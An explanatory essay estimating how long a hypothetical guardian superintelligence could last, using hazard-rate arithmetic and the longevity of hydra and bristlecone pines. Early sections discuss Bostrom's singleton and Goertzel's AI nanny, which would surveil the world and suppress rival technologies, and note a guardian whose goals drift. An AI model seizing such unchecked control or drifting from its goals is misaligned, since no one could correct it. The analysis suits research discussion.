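# Biological longevity as a model for how long an AI guardian could last

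## What is a guardian, and how is its expected lifespan estimated?

A guardian is a hypothetical superintelligent AI, far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, with the lasting job of protecting humanity from existential risks. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines these as risks "that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". They include extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia with no way out.

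A guardian's job could last a very long time. Humanity is about 200,000 years old, and Ord expects the Earth to stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more. If people settled space, they might have trillions of years. No human institution has come close to lasting a million years, but some living things have, at least in a sense, so biology is an obvious place to look for evidence about how long a guardian could last.

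### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general form of the idea in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). He defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and to control the major features of its domain. A world government could be a singleton, and so could a friendly superintelligent machine if nothing else was strong enough to thwart it. Such a machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost invisible in daily life. Bostrom thought that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable".

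AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a more modest version in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*. The nanny would be smarter than people, though not dramatically so, and would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge force of robots. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its built-in goals, which would include stopping any technology that threatened its work and handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves once the children have grown up. If humanity still wasn't ready after 200 years, one option was to launch the nanny again. Goertzel's later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allowed for a nanny that would hold off runaway machine intelligence forever.

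A guardian would have to meet a standard set by Ord. *What is existential security*, a post that quotes *The Precipice* at length, gives his phrase for it, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Even a low risk adds up if it persists. At a steady 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, a small fraction of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead shrank by a tenth each century (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%), the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be just over 90%. Ord had norms and institutions in mind for keeping the risk low, and a guardian is another candidate.

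A guardian's obvious weakness is that no other power could step in if it failed. Bostrom pointed out that when a single state ruins itself, other states can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reformers. Under a singleton none of that happens, and "All the eggs are in one basket." Robin Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* likewise calls global governance in general a single point of failure. A guardian that did its job well would probably make the problem worse. Goertzel's version deliberately suppresses rival technologies, and people who had relied on it for thousands of years would have little reason to maintain their own defences. Goertzel replied only "Oops" to the case in which somebody notices a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody can undo the mistake.

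A guardian can also fail while still running. If its goals drifted away from protecting people, it would no longer be a guardian, and it might be worse than having none. Goertzel thought a nanny AI would be easier to build than an AI that keeps its goals while rapidly rewriting itself. But according to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems.

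Some writers are still optimistic about lifespan. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that institutions run by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could faithfully pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years and plausibly trillions. It names alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources as the main limits. The claim is about feasibility and rests on engineering methods: digital error correction, redundant copies and constant testing. A sceptic will want to know how long seemingly durable things have lasted in the past.

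### The reference class problem

To estimate the odds that a customer will die this year, an insurer looks at what happened to similar people. Those people are a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate the odds for a new one. Choosing a reference class is difficult because everyone belongs to many. A customer might be a 60-year-old, a smoker and a marathon runner, and those three groups die at different rates.

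Philosophers have usually treated the reference class problem as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as the frequency of an event within a class. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argued that versions of it also affect the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts of probability. Someone who treats the odds for a guardian as a personal degree of belief therefore still has to decide what a guardian resembles. A guardian would be a piece of software, a governing institution, a machine that repairs itself and possibly a family of copies, and each description suggests a different lifespan.

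The choice of reference class can change an estimate greatly, even when the subject is familiar. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years to estimate humanity's risk of extinction from natural causes. They concluded that the annual probability is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and likely below 1 in 87,000. When they used the longer record of the whole genus *Homo*, the likely bound for the same population fell tenfold, to 1 in 870,000. Both results at least imply that the risk is low. There is less reason to expect such agreement for a guardian, which has no track record and no close relatives.

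### The arithmetic of lasting

Annual odds like these are hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance that something still existing at the start of a year ends during that year. Researchers on ageing apply the same quantity to death, which *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (2018) describes as the probability that a typical individual now alive will soon die. The survival function, S(t), is the probability of still existing at time t. It equals exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the total of the hazard up to time t.

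*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, gives an example in which the hazard of losing control over AI stays at 0.01 a month. Over twelve months, the cumulative hazard is H = 0.12, so the chance of losing control within the year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%.

When the hazard is a constant h, the probability of surviving to time t is exp(−ht) and the mean lifetime is 1/h. Something with a constant hazard does not age. A radioactive atom is the standard example, because its chance of decaying in the coming year is the same however long it has already lasted.

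For a guardian to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its cumulative hazard over that time can be at most −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, which is an average of roughly 1 in 10 million a year. A guardian with a *mean* life of a million years would fall short, because its hazard is 1 in a million a year. Its chance of lasting the full million years is exp(−1), or 37%, and half of all such guardians would be gone after about 693,000 years. The table gives the highest average hazard that meets each target.

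| Time to survive | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 1 in 1,900 a year | 1 in 20,000 a year |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 95,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| 1 million years | 1 in 9.5 million a year | 1 in 100 million a year |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 9.5 billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |

Goertzel's 200-year nanny, in the top row, could be about 5,000 times less reliable than the million-year guardian and still have the same odds of completing its mandate, because its mandate is so much shorter.

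A guardian's risk may depend on more than calendar time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates state hazard, which builds up for as long as a model of a given capability exists, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. By extension, a guardian that upgraded itself would run a risk at every upgrade as well as in every year, and frequent upgrades could use up its allowance of 0.105 quickly.

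### When the hazard rises with age

The hazard for adult humans rises with age instead of staying constant. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz showed that adult death rates grow exponentially, a pattern that demographers write as m(t) = α·exp(βt), where α sets the starting level and β the speed of ageing. Flietner, Heidergott and colleagues (2025), in *A unifying theory of aging and mortality*, fitted the equation to US men in the 2010s and got an α of about 0.000058 and a β of about 0.085 a year, so the death rate doubles roughly every eight years. On those figures, a man's chance of dying within the year is about 1 in 575 at age 40 and 1 in 19 at age 80. If the rate stayed at its age-40 level, he could expect to live another 575 years.

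An exponentially rising hazard would also greatly shorten a guardian's lifespan. Suppose a guardian's hazard starts at only 1 in 10 million a year but doubles every thousand years, which is ageing more than a hundred times slower than a human's. Its chance of survival drops below 90% after about 9,500 years and below 50% after about 12,200. With a constant hazard, it would take a little over a million years to drop below 90%. If the hazard rises exponentially at any steady rate, its starting level hardly matters over long periods.

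Gompertz also suggested that death might come from chance or from "an increased inability to withstand destruction", and later actuaries added a constant to his equation to represent chance. *Deciphering death* (Kirkwood, 2015) describes how engineers explain the two patterns. If a machine stops when any one part fails, its hazard is roughly constant. If it has spare parts that nobody can replace, early failures do no visible harm, but they use up the spares, and the hazard climbs. Redundancy without repair therefore produces ageing, which is a concern for any plan to protect a guardian by storing a fixed number of backups.

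A guardian that replaced its parts might well avoid this. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* states that digital beings would be inherently immune to biological ageing. This is true, but it removes only one source of rising hazard and leaves the constant term unchanged. A constant hazard can still be high. In the life tables that Gompertz studied, the annual death rate levelled off at about 0.25 from age 92, which leaves a person three or four more years on average.

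### Unknown hazards and surviving cases

All of these calculations treat the hazard as a known number. Suppose that engineers cannot tell whether a guardian's hazard is 1 in 10 million a year or 1 in 10,000, and think the two equally likely. Its chance of surviving a million years is the average of the chances under each hazard, which is about 45%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the guardian has the lower hazard. Averaging the hazards instead gives about 1 in 20,000 a year, which would wrongly imply that surviving a million years is practically impossible.

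If that guardian were still running after 100,000 years, an observer could be almost certain that it was the good kind, and would expect it to last far longer than anyone had predicted at the start, even though the machine itself had not improved. Ord (2023) shows more generally in *The Lindy Effect* that when the size of a constant hazard is uncertain, the estimated hazard falls over time, because survival is evidence against the higher values. The death rate of a mixed population also falls, even if no member gets sturdier, because the fragile members die first.

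Researchers disagree about whether the success rates of present-day AI agents can show how their chance of failing changes during a task. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up an earlier assumption that agents have a constant hazard, or chance of failing per minute of a task. Curves fitted to their success rates suggested that the hazard falls as the task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replied that the curves cannot show this. A mix of hard and easy tasks, each with a constant hazard, yields the same pooled curve, and tasks whose hazards rise can also yield it. Zhao's mathematics also applies to any pooled record of lifespans, including those of animals and species.

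Survivorship bias is the related error of judging typical lifespans from only the cases that happened to survive. Suppose builders put up 100 houses, and 300 years later five are standing. A visitor who inspects those five will conclude that people built to last in those days, because the other 95 are no longer there to inspect. Humanity's own survival record could mislead us in the same way, since no extinct species is around to calculate its odds. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered this bias and judged that it was unlikely to affect their bounds.

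### What counts as survival in biology

No settled literature compares the lifespan of an AI guardian with the lifespans of living things. Biologists measure death rates for other reasons, and the writers who expect AI institutions to last for millions of years argue mostly from technology. Any conclusion about one field drawn from the other is an analogy. It must also specify which biological entity lasted, because there are candidates at three levels.

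An organism survives as long as its body stays alive, even if most of its cells have been replaced. The nearest equivalent is a single guardian under continuous maintenance.

The germline is the line of cells that passes genetic material from one generation to the next. The body's other cells, the soma, die with the body. A germline survives as long as at least one chain of descent stays unbroken, however many bodies die. A guardian that built its own successor, which then built another, would persist in the same way.

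A species survives as long as some population of it remains. It ends when its last member dies, or when its descendants have changed so much that palaeontologists give them a different name. Palaeontologists usually estimate a species' duration from its first and last known fossils. A population of guardians, copied and varied over time, would be roughly comparable to a species.

Life can easily continue at one level while it ends at another. A species is barely affected when one of its members dies, and a germline can continue through a long series of species. Every human's ancestors were once single cells and later fish, and the germline has continued unbroken throughout. A line of descent can last for an immense time while almost everything about its members changes, so a guardian needs goal fidelity as well as continuity, meaning that its later goals still match the ones it was given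 at the start.

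## How do hydra and bristlecone pines avoid ageing, and what kills them?

Biologists define ageing, or senescence, as a rise in an organism's hazard rate, or a fall in its fertility, with age after maturity. Some organisms seem to show neither, and biologists describe them as having negligible senescence. This means that nobody has measured any ageing in them over the period observed, though they can still die.

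Hydra, a genus of freshwater animals less than a centimetre long, and the Great Basin bristlecone pine (*Pinus longaeva*), a mountain tree of California, Nevada and Utah, are two of the best-known examples of biological longevity. They are about the closest thing in biology to a single guardian that maintains itself. A hydra replaces its whole body every few weeks, while a bristlecone barely grows and can live on after most of its trunk has died.

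### How a hydra renews its body

A hydra is a relative of jellyfish and corals. Its body is a hollow tube, two layers of cells thick, with a sticky foot at one end and a mouth ringed by tentacles at the other. It has 30,000 to 200,000 cells of about 20 types, according to *DNA Repair Repertoire of the Enigmatic Hydra* (Barve, Galande and colleagues, 2021). All these cells come from three lines of stem cells, which keep dividing and can produce specialised cells. One line produces the outer layer and another produces the inner layer. The third, the interstitial stem cells, produces everything else, including nerve cells, eggs and sperm.

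A hydra continually replaces its cells. Stem cells in the middle of its body divide throughout its life, and the new cells push older ones towards the head or foot. The older cells take on the specialised work of the part they reach, and the hydra sheds them at the ends of its body. A well-fed hydra makes more cells than it sheds. The surplus goes into a bud on its side, which grows its own head and foot and drops off as a new hydra, so the parent stays the same size. The parent replaces all of its cells within about 20 days, or more than 60 times in four years.

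Daniel Martínez, who has studied hydra since the 1990s, says in bioGraphic's *Hydras (Hydra viridissima)*: "There are no old cells." That is true of the specialised cells, but the lines of stem cells go on indefinitely, and each division is a chance to copy a mistake. Hydra appear to have the full set of DNA repair pathways found in other animals, yet many errors still get through. *Hydra has mammal-like mutation rates facilitating fast adaptation despite its nonaging phenotype* (2024) describes the sequencing of six stem cells from one animal, whose laboratory strain descends from a single polyp caught in 1973. It estimates that each cell's line had divided between 4,600 and 14,300 times since then, and that the mutation rate per division was at least as high as in humans or mice. Unusually accurate copying therefore can't be what protects hydra from ageing.

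Hydra may avoid ageing partly by disposing of damaged cells. In a 2015 article for the magazine *MaxPlanckResearch*, the journalist Klaus Wilhelm describes an experiment at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research in Rostock, Germany, in which researchers exposed hydra to ultraviolet light or hydrogen peroxide. About 30% died straight away. Some survivors grew extra heads or split tentacles, but most recovered their normal shape. According to the biologist Ralf Schaible, who worked on the experiment, a lightly damaged hydra sends the affected cells to its foot and tentacles, where they specialise and soon die. A badly damaged hydra may get rid of the affected cells by packing them into its buds. Other badly damaged hydra move their few healthy cells into a bud, which grows into a healthy animal, and then die.

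### How long would a hydra live?

Martínez (1998), in *Mortality patterns suggest lack of senescence in hydra*, followed three groups of hydra for four years. Very few animals died, the death rate didn't rise, and there was no apparent decline in reproduction. Four years is a long time for an animal that can start budding within about a week of birth, but perhaps not long enough to show whether it ever ages.

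Schaible, Scheuerlein and colleagues later ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Constant mortality and fertility over age in Hydra* (2015). They tracked 2,256 animals from two species, divided into 12 cohorts and kept in one laboratory in Germany and another in California. They recorded 3.9 million days of individual life, averaging nearly five years per animal. Death rates were low and constant in every cohort, and fertility did not systematically fall with age.

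The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Forever young* (2015) describes the German half of the experiment, which began in March 2006. Each polyp lived in its own small glass dish, with no predators, a constant temperature of 18 °C and a natural cycle of day and night. Three times a week, staff used pipettes to place tiny crustaceans directly into its tentacles. On average, only about five animals a year died naturally.

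The paper gives cohort ages of up to 41 years, but these count the age of the clone, meaning all the animals that descend from one ancestor by budding. Archer and Hosken explain in *Evolution: Escaping the Inevitability of Ageing*, a commentary on the study, that the experiment ran for about eight years and that some cohorts came from clones that were already more than 33 years old. The clone ages are still useful evidence. If damage built up in the stem cells from one generation of buds to the next, animals from old clones should have died faster than animals from young ones, and they did not.

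The most widely repeated figure for hydra comes from an earlier paper, *Diversity of ageing across the tree of life* (Jones, Scheuerlein and colleagues, 2014), which estimated that 5% of adult hydra would still be alive after 1,400 years in the laboratory. The paper extrapolated this from a death rate, though later writers often report the 1,400 years as a lifespan or even as an observation. If the hazard is constant, 5% survival at 1,400 years implies a hazard of ln(20)/1,400, or about 0.2% a year. The mean lifespan would then be about 470 years, and half of the animals would be dead after about 325.

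In ten of the 12 cohorts in the 2015 study, about one hydra in 167 died each year. The rate was several times lower in the other two. According to Wilhelm's article, about one in 220 of the German animals died each year.

| Source of the death rate | Deaths per year | Mean life | 5% still alive after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | 0.21% | 470 years | 1,400 years |
| Wilhelm | 0.45% | 220 years | 660 years |
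| Schaible and colleagues, ten cohorts | 0.6% | 167 years | 500 years |
| Schaible and colleagues, two cohorts | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 3,000 years |

The means in the table are calculated from the published rates, assuming the hazard never changes. They vary widely partly because so few animals died. Five natural deaths a year for eight years is about 40 in total, and a few more or fewer in one cohort would change its projected lifespan by centuries.

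The death rates also leave out accidents. Most of the hydra that died in Rostock had stuck to the lid of the dish and dried out, or had been dropped on the floor. The researchers excluded these deaths, which makes sense for a study of ageing. But if accidents caused more than half of all deaths, a natural death rate of 0.6% a year would mean an overall rate above 1.2% and a mean life of less than about 83 years, even with people looking after the animals full time. Anyone estimating how long a guardian will last has to count accidents as well as ageing.

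A bigger weakness is the assumption that the hazard stays flat for 14 centuries, when nobody has observed an animal for much more than a decade. Suppose that hydra do age, but so slowly that their hazard doubles once a century. It would rise by about 6% over an eight-year experiment. Even across the 41 years spanned by the oldest clones, it would rise by only a third, which would be hard to detect from a few dozen deaths. But if the hazard started at 0.2% a year, just 5% of animals would be left after about 340 years, not 1,400. The experiments rule out ageing at anything like the usual speed for a small animal, but they are weak evidence about hazard over the next 14 centuries. Schaible told Wilhelm, "I think immortality is impossible", even for hydra.

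Wild hydra rarely live long enough for ageing to matter, because disease, drought, frost and predators kill them first. *Hydra has mammal-like mutation rates* gives their average lifespan as a matter of weeks. Even if that average were as long as ten weeks, a hydra in one of the ten ordinary laboratory cohorts could expect to live nearly 900 times longer. Wild and laboratory hydra have the same body and the same powers of repair, so almost all of the difference comes from their surroundings.

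### A hydra that ages in the cold

*Hydra oligactis*, a close relative, can lose this protection quickly. At 18 °C, it reproduces by budding and shows no sign of ageing. When the water cools, as it does in nature at the start of winter, it switches to sexual reproduction, and many of the adults then deteriorate. *Resource availability modulates the effect of body size on reproductive development* describes how a substantial share of the parents die over the next few months, leaving behind eggs that can survive freezing.

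*Deficient autophagy in epithelial stem cells drives aging in the freshwater cnidarian Hydra* (Tomczyk, Suknovic and colleagues, 2020) compared two closely related strains of this species after a move from 18 °C to 10 °C. In the cold-sensitive strain, about 90% of the animals grew testes. They stopped budding within four weeks, lost the ability to regrow a severed head within about a month, and died within about three. In the cold-resistant strain, only about 30% became sexually mature, and those animals later recovered. All the resistant animals were healthy after 300 days in the cold.

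The researchers traced part of the difference to autophagy, the process by which a cell breaks down and recycles its own worn-out contents. This process worked poorly in the cold-sensitive strain. When they blocked a gene needed for autophagy in *Hydra vulgaris*, a species that normally doesn't age, those animals began to age too. To keep a hydra young, its cells must clear out their own waste as well as constantly divide.

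Researchers disagree over what triggers the decline. Tomczyk and colleagues also gave the cold-sensitive strain hydroxyurea, a drug that kills fast-dividing cells, and reported that the animals aged at 18 °C without reproducing sexually. Marami-Zonouz, Arc and colleagues (2026), in *Metabolic Signatures of Aging and Gametogenesis in Hydra oligactis*, tried the same drug and concluded that it had simply poisoned the animals. Cold caused a more gradual decline, over 16 weeks. By week eight, females had 46% of their original number of epithelial cells, which form the two body layers, and males had 32%. Taurine, a compound whose shortage is linked to ageing in other animals, had dropped sharply by week four. Adding taurine to the water partly reversed the early loss of stem cells.

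Ageing also changes the animal's electrical pattern. All living cells keep a small voltage across their outer membranes, and in some embryos the pattern of these voltages helps to guide growth. Kapsetaki, Pimkina and colleagues (2025), in *The Bioelectrics of Immortality and Mortality in Cold-Sensitive Hydra oligactis*, used a voltage-sensitive dye to compare 16 hydra kept at 22 °C with 16 ageing ones kept at 10 °C. At 10 °C, animals of this strain start ageing within 30 days and are dead by day 150. Across the whole body, the electrical pattern became sharper with age, though the team had expected it to blur. The contrast between the foot and the middle of the body weakened, and the ageing animals' cells had a larger voltage on average. The experiment cannot show whether the voltage changes cause any of the decline, because the cold-kept animals were also producing eggs and sperm.

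*Hydra oligactis* shows the difficulty of inferring a guardian's lifespan from tests. A laboratory that kept it at 18 °C for ten years would have found a flat hazard and might have projected centuries of life. At 10 °C, the same animal lives only a few months. A flat hazard measured in one environment can't be assumed to hold in another.

### Tumours that pass to the buds

Hydra can also develop tumours, and in some strains the parent passes them to its offspring. Domazet-Lošo and colleagues first reported naturally occurring cases, in two laboratory strains. Boutry, Buysse and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneously occurring tumors in different wild-derived strains of hydra*, then found similar growths in both males and females of three *Hydra oligactis* strains recently collected in France and Hungary. The first swellings appeared within one to four months of capture. The tumours seem to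 consist largely of abnormal interstitial stem cells, so they arise from the same dividing cells that renew the body.

In *De novo evolution of transmissible tumours in hydra*, Tissot, Meliani and colleagues (2024) watched a transmissible tumour become better at passing from parent to bud. They collected wild hydra from a French lake and fed some of them heavily, since rich feeding encourages tumours. Among buds from parents with tumours, 17 of 72 developed tumours, compared with 5 of 74 buds from healthy parents. The team then kept breeding from the buds that developed tumours. Over four generations, the share of buds that inherited the tumour rose from 35% to 84%.

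In an older laboratory strain with the same problem, a new bud looks healthy for four or five weeks before the tumour shows. Budding usually lets a hydra leave damage behind, but here it passes a hidden fault to every new animal. *Symbiont Reintroduction Alters Tumor Progression and Life‐History Traits* reports that by April 2026, spontaneous tumours had become so common in one experiment that the researchers had no tumour-free animals left for a control group.

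These cases come from *Hydra oligactis* and one other species, not from the two species in the long mortality experiment, so they don't overturn its results. They do show that endless cell division carries a risk, because any line of cells that escapes control can keep dividing too. A guardian that constantly rebuilt itself would run a similar risk if a fault got into the rebuilding process.

### How a bristlecone pine survives its own death

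Unlike a hydra, which sheds its old parts, a bristlecone pine keeps them, and most of an ancient bristlecone is dead wood. The living part of the trunk is mainly a thin layer under the bark called the cambium, whose cells divide to make new wood on the inside and new bark on the outside.

A bristlecone pine grows in sectors. Each large root supplies water mainly to the strip of trunk and the branches directly above it. If erosion exposes a root and kills it, that strip dies but the others survive. After a few thousand years of such losses, the bark may have died back from most of the trunk, leaving a single ribbon of living tissue, usually on the side sheltered from the wind. According to The Gymnosperm Database's *Pinus longaeva*, some researchers think this "strip-bark" form is an adaptation that helps the tree live longer. A tree that makes very little wood each year can put it all into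 one narrow strip, which keeps the cambium there thick and healthy.

Bristlecones also grow and replace their needles extremely slowly. Their needles stay on the tree for 10 to 43 years, among the longest known for any plant. The editor of the database photographed the largest known specimen twice, 20 years apart, and could see no difference between the pictures, even in the small twigs.

Bristlecone pine wood is dense and full of resin, which helps keep out rot and insects. It decays so slowly in the cold, dry air of the high mountains that some fallen wood is more than 10,000 years old. Wind-blown ice and sand wear the wood away instead, sometimes removing the rings from the tree's early life, so nobody can count the tree's full age.

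Much of the rest of the bristlecones' longevity comes from where they grow. They live at up to about 3,650 metres, often on limestone or dolomite, where few other trees can survive. On the mountains near Las Vegas, they share the lower slopes with firs and other pines, but at the top they grow alone. Widely spaced trees on bare ground have little competition for water, and there is little fuel to carry a fire between them. Old bristlecones, like the hydra in its dish, benefit from unusual surroundings, but the bristlecones' surroundings are safe because they are too harsh for most other life.

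Methuselah, a bristlecone pine in the White Mountains of California, is the oldest living tree with a confirmed age. Its oldest recorded ring dates from 2800 BC, which made it at least 4,825 years old in 2026. The sample came from about a metre above the ground, so the tree is probably some decades older. There are reports of a nearby tree over 5,000 years old, but nobody has been able to find the wood core used for that count.

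### Do old bristlecones age?

In *Does bristlecone pine senesce?*, Lanner and Connor (2001) looked for signs of decline in trees aged 23 to 4,713 years. They examined the tissues that carry water and sugars, measured the yearly growth of shoots, and tested pollen, seeds and seedlings for the effects of accumulated mutations. None of these measures got significantly worse with age. They concluded that the idea of senescence did not apply to these trees.

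Munné-Bosch (2020) disagreed with this kind of conclusion in *Long-Lived Trees Are Not Immortal*. Trees that have lived for thousands of years are so rare that researchers can't study enough of them to rule out very slow ageing. *Horizons in the evolution of aging* gives a precedent in turtles, which biologists long considered a strong example of negligible senescence until a study found that their survival and reproduction decline with age. The animals in earlier work may not have been old enough to show the decline.

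Lanner and Connor could only sample living trees, so their method is also open to survivorship bias. If some bristlecones weaken after 3,000 years and die soon afterwards, few of them will be alive to sample at 4,000, and the trees that are left will look very fit. The study also measured how well the tissues worked, not how often trees of each age died. It is good evidence that a bristlecone's growing tissue can stay healthy for nearly five millennia, but it doesn't show whether the tree's yearly risk of death stays constant over that time.

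### The luck of the oldest trees

A tree can become very old without any special resistance to death. In *Old and ancient trees are life history lottery winners and vital evolutionary resources for long-term adaptive capacity*, Cannon, Piovesan and Munné-Bosch (2022) modelled forests in which every tree had the same chance of dying each year, whatever its age. Most trees died fairly young, but a few, purely by chance, escaped lightning, wind, disease and every other cause of death for many times the typical lifespan.

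If a million bristlecones reach maturity and only one is still alive after 4,800 years, a constant hazard would have to be ln(1,000,000)/4,800, or about 1 in 350 a year. The average tree would live for about 350 years, and half would be dead by 240. The oldest tree would have lived almost 14 times as long as the average, despite being no tougher than its neighbours. Starting with ten million trees lowers the average only to about 300 years, so the result doesn't depend much on the size of the forest.

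Under this model, a 4,800-year-old bristlecone can expect to live another 350 years, the same as one that has just matured. Its age would therefore be far too high an estimate of how long bristlecones typically live, or of how much longer this one will live.

Real bristlecones don't all face the same hazard. Trees on high, dry slopes have fewer natural enemies than trees lower down in mixed forest, and strip-bark growth probably helps too. When hazards vary, a very old tree is likely to be in one of the safer spots, so its age is some evidence that it will keep surviving. Luck and location are hard to separate with so few ancient trees. Either way, Methuselah is an extreme case from a very large population, so the mean lifespan is a much better guide to a single guardian's prospects than the record.

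### What kills bristlecones

In 1964, a graduate student cut down the oldest bristlecone pine whose age has been established, a tree called Prometheus on Wheeler Peak in Nevada. The US Forest Service had approved the felling. Everyone involved knew that the tree was exceptionally old compared with those around it, but none of them knew how old until someone counted the rings. The final figure was 4,844 years.

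In the nineteenth century, miners near Eureka, Nevada, also cut down nearly all the bristlecones on the top of Prospect Mountain to use in the mines. They preferred the species because its wood was stronger and tougher than that of any other tree in the state. The dense wood that had helped the trees withstand rot, insects and weather therefore gave miners a reason to cut them down.

Climate is now changing what kills bristlecone pines again. In *Great Basin bristlecone pine mortality*, Bentz and colleagues (2022) linked recent deaths in Utah and Death Valley National Park to a combination of drought and bark beetles. The beetles tunnel into the living tissue under the bark. A healthy pine can flood the tunnels with resin, but a pine that is short of water has less resin.

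Growth in sectors protects a tree well against local damage, because a tree that loses one root loses only one strip. It offers little help in a severe drought, which reaches every root of every tree on the mountain in the same year. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or shared flaw disables all the copies of a system together. Such failures are the main reason why ten backups rarely make anything ten times safer.

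Warming also has a more gradual effect. The Gymnosperm Database reports that it is making bristlecones less able to compete with limber pine (*Pinus flexilis*), which has been spreading above the old treeline. Bristlecones have survived large climate changes before. During the ice ages they grew much lower down, in places covering valley floors that now hold only sagebrush. But the species moved by spreading seeds over many generations, which does not help an individual tree, and it cannot move higher if it already grows at the top of a mountain.

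### Not ageing is different from lasting

The study by Jones and colleagues that produced the 1,400-year figure for hydra is also the best evidence on how ageing relates to lifespan in general. They compared 46 species: 11 mammals, 12 other vertebrates, 10 invertebrates, 12 plants and an alga. For each species, they took the death rate at the age when only 5% of adults were still alive and divided it by the average death rate between maturity and that age. A ratio of one means no ageing, and higher ratios mean steeper ageing.

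Modern Japanese women showed the most extreme rise, with a death rate at age 102 more than 20 times their adult average. The white mangrove's death rate fell with age, and at 123 years it was less than half the adult average. Across all 46 species, how steeply a species aged had no statistically significant correlation with how long it lived (the correlation was −0.13).

The collared flycatcher, a small European songbird, has a roughly constant death rate through adult life, as a hydra does. But only 5% of adults are still alive after five years, which implies that nearly half of them die every year. Japanese women live about 20 times as long as the flycatcher, even though their death rate rises more steeply with age than that of any other group in the study.

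*Perspectives of Homo sapiens lifespan extension* criticises the study on this point, objecting that its ranking puts the great tit, another songbird, next to hydra among the species that don't age, when great tits just die too soon to grow old. The objection is fair if the aim is to learn what happens inside an ageing body. For predicting survival, it hardly matters whether the bird would eventually have aged, because something else will kill it first.

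A guardian could likewise be free of ageing and still not last long. Goertzel's proposed AI nanny would have to work for 200 years. If it had the same hazard as hydra in the ten ordinary cohorts, it would have a 30% chance of lasting that long. The chance would be 82% with the hazard of the two best cohorts, and 56% with the imaginary bristlecone forest's hazard of 1 in 350. All three chances are below the 90% target. For a guardian that has to last a million years, even the best hydra hazard is about 9,500 times too high.

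Those hydra figures also come from animals that people fed three times a week, kept at a steady temperature and protected from predators. The researchers then left accidents out of the count. Nobody would provide that kind of protection for a guardian, whose job is to provide it for everyone else.

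## Why do most bodies age, and could a body avoid it altogether?

An animal can build itself from a single cell, yet most animals can't keep the finished body in working order. *Extracellular Matrix Dynamics as an Emerging yet Understudied Hallmark of Aging* quotes the biologist George C. Williams, who in 1957 found it remarkable that they fail at "the much simpler task of merely maintaining what is already formed".

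The second law of thermodynamics, which people sometimes blame for ageing, doesn't require a living body to age. Under that law, disorder never decreases in an isolated system, but a body isn't isolated. It takes in energy as food and can use it to replace damaged parts, as a hydra does every few weeks.

Most biologists explain ageing through evolution, and their main theories imply that a body, or a well-designed machine, could in principle avoid it. But Nelson and Masel (2017) argue in *Intercellular competition and the inevitability of multicellular aging* that anything made of many cells must age, however well it has evolved. An AI guardian would probably consist of many semi-independent parts, so their argument might apply to it too.

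### How evolution allows ageing

Natural selection acts more weakly on the old than on the young, as Peter Medawar proposed in 1951. Even an animal that never aged would eventually die of hunger, disease or an accident. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* explains that old animals therefore contribute fewer offspring to the next generation "simply because there are fewer of them".

If an animal had a constant 10% chance of dying each year and bred at a steady rate from birth, a mutation that killed it at the age of five would reduce its expected offspring by 59%. Selection would soon remove that mutation. A mutation that killed it at 40 would reduce its expected offspring by only 1.5%. Harmful mutations that act late in life can therefore build up over generations. William Hamilton put the argument into mathematical form in 1966.

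Williams added that some genes help early in life and do harm later, an effect biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy. Suppose a mutation raises the imaginary animal's fertility by 2% but kills it at 40. Its carriers would have about 0.5% more offspring than animals without it, so the mutation would spread. Williams had no genetic evidence for such trade-offs in 1957. *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?* (Austad and Hoffman, 2018) reports that evidence has since accumulated and that the trade-offs are common, perhaps ubiquitous.

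According to Thomas Kirkwood's "disposable soma" theory, from the 1970s, an animal has a limited supply of energy, and whatever it uses to repair its body it can't use to grow or breed. If something will probably kill the animal within ten years, maintaining a body that could last a thousand wastes energy. *New hallmarks of ageing*, which summarises a 2022 meeting in Copenhagen, reports Kirkwood's talk on the theory and gives the example of growth leaving less energy for DNA repair.

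A minority of researchers think evolution selects for ageing directly. The New England Complex Systems Institute argues that evolution often favours shorter lives where resources are scarce and the pressure to reproduce is intense.

None of these theories implies that ageing is physically necessary. Nelson and Masel themselves say that if Medawar and Williams gave the whole explanation, ending ageing would be "a practical challenge rather than a fundamental impossibility". A guardian's engineers could provide as much repair as it needed and plan for its thousandth year as carefully as for its first.

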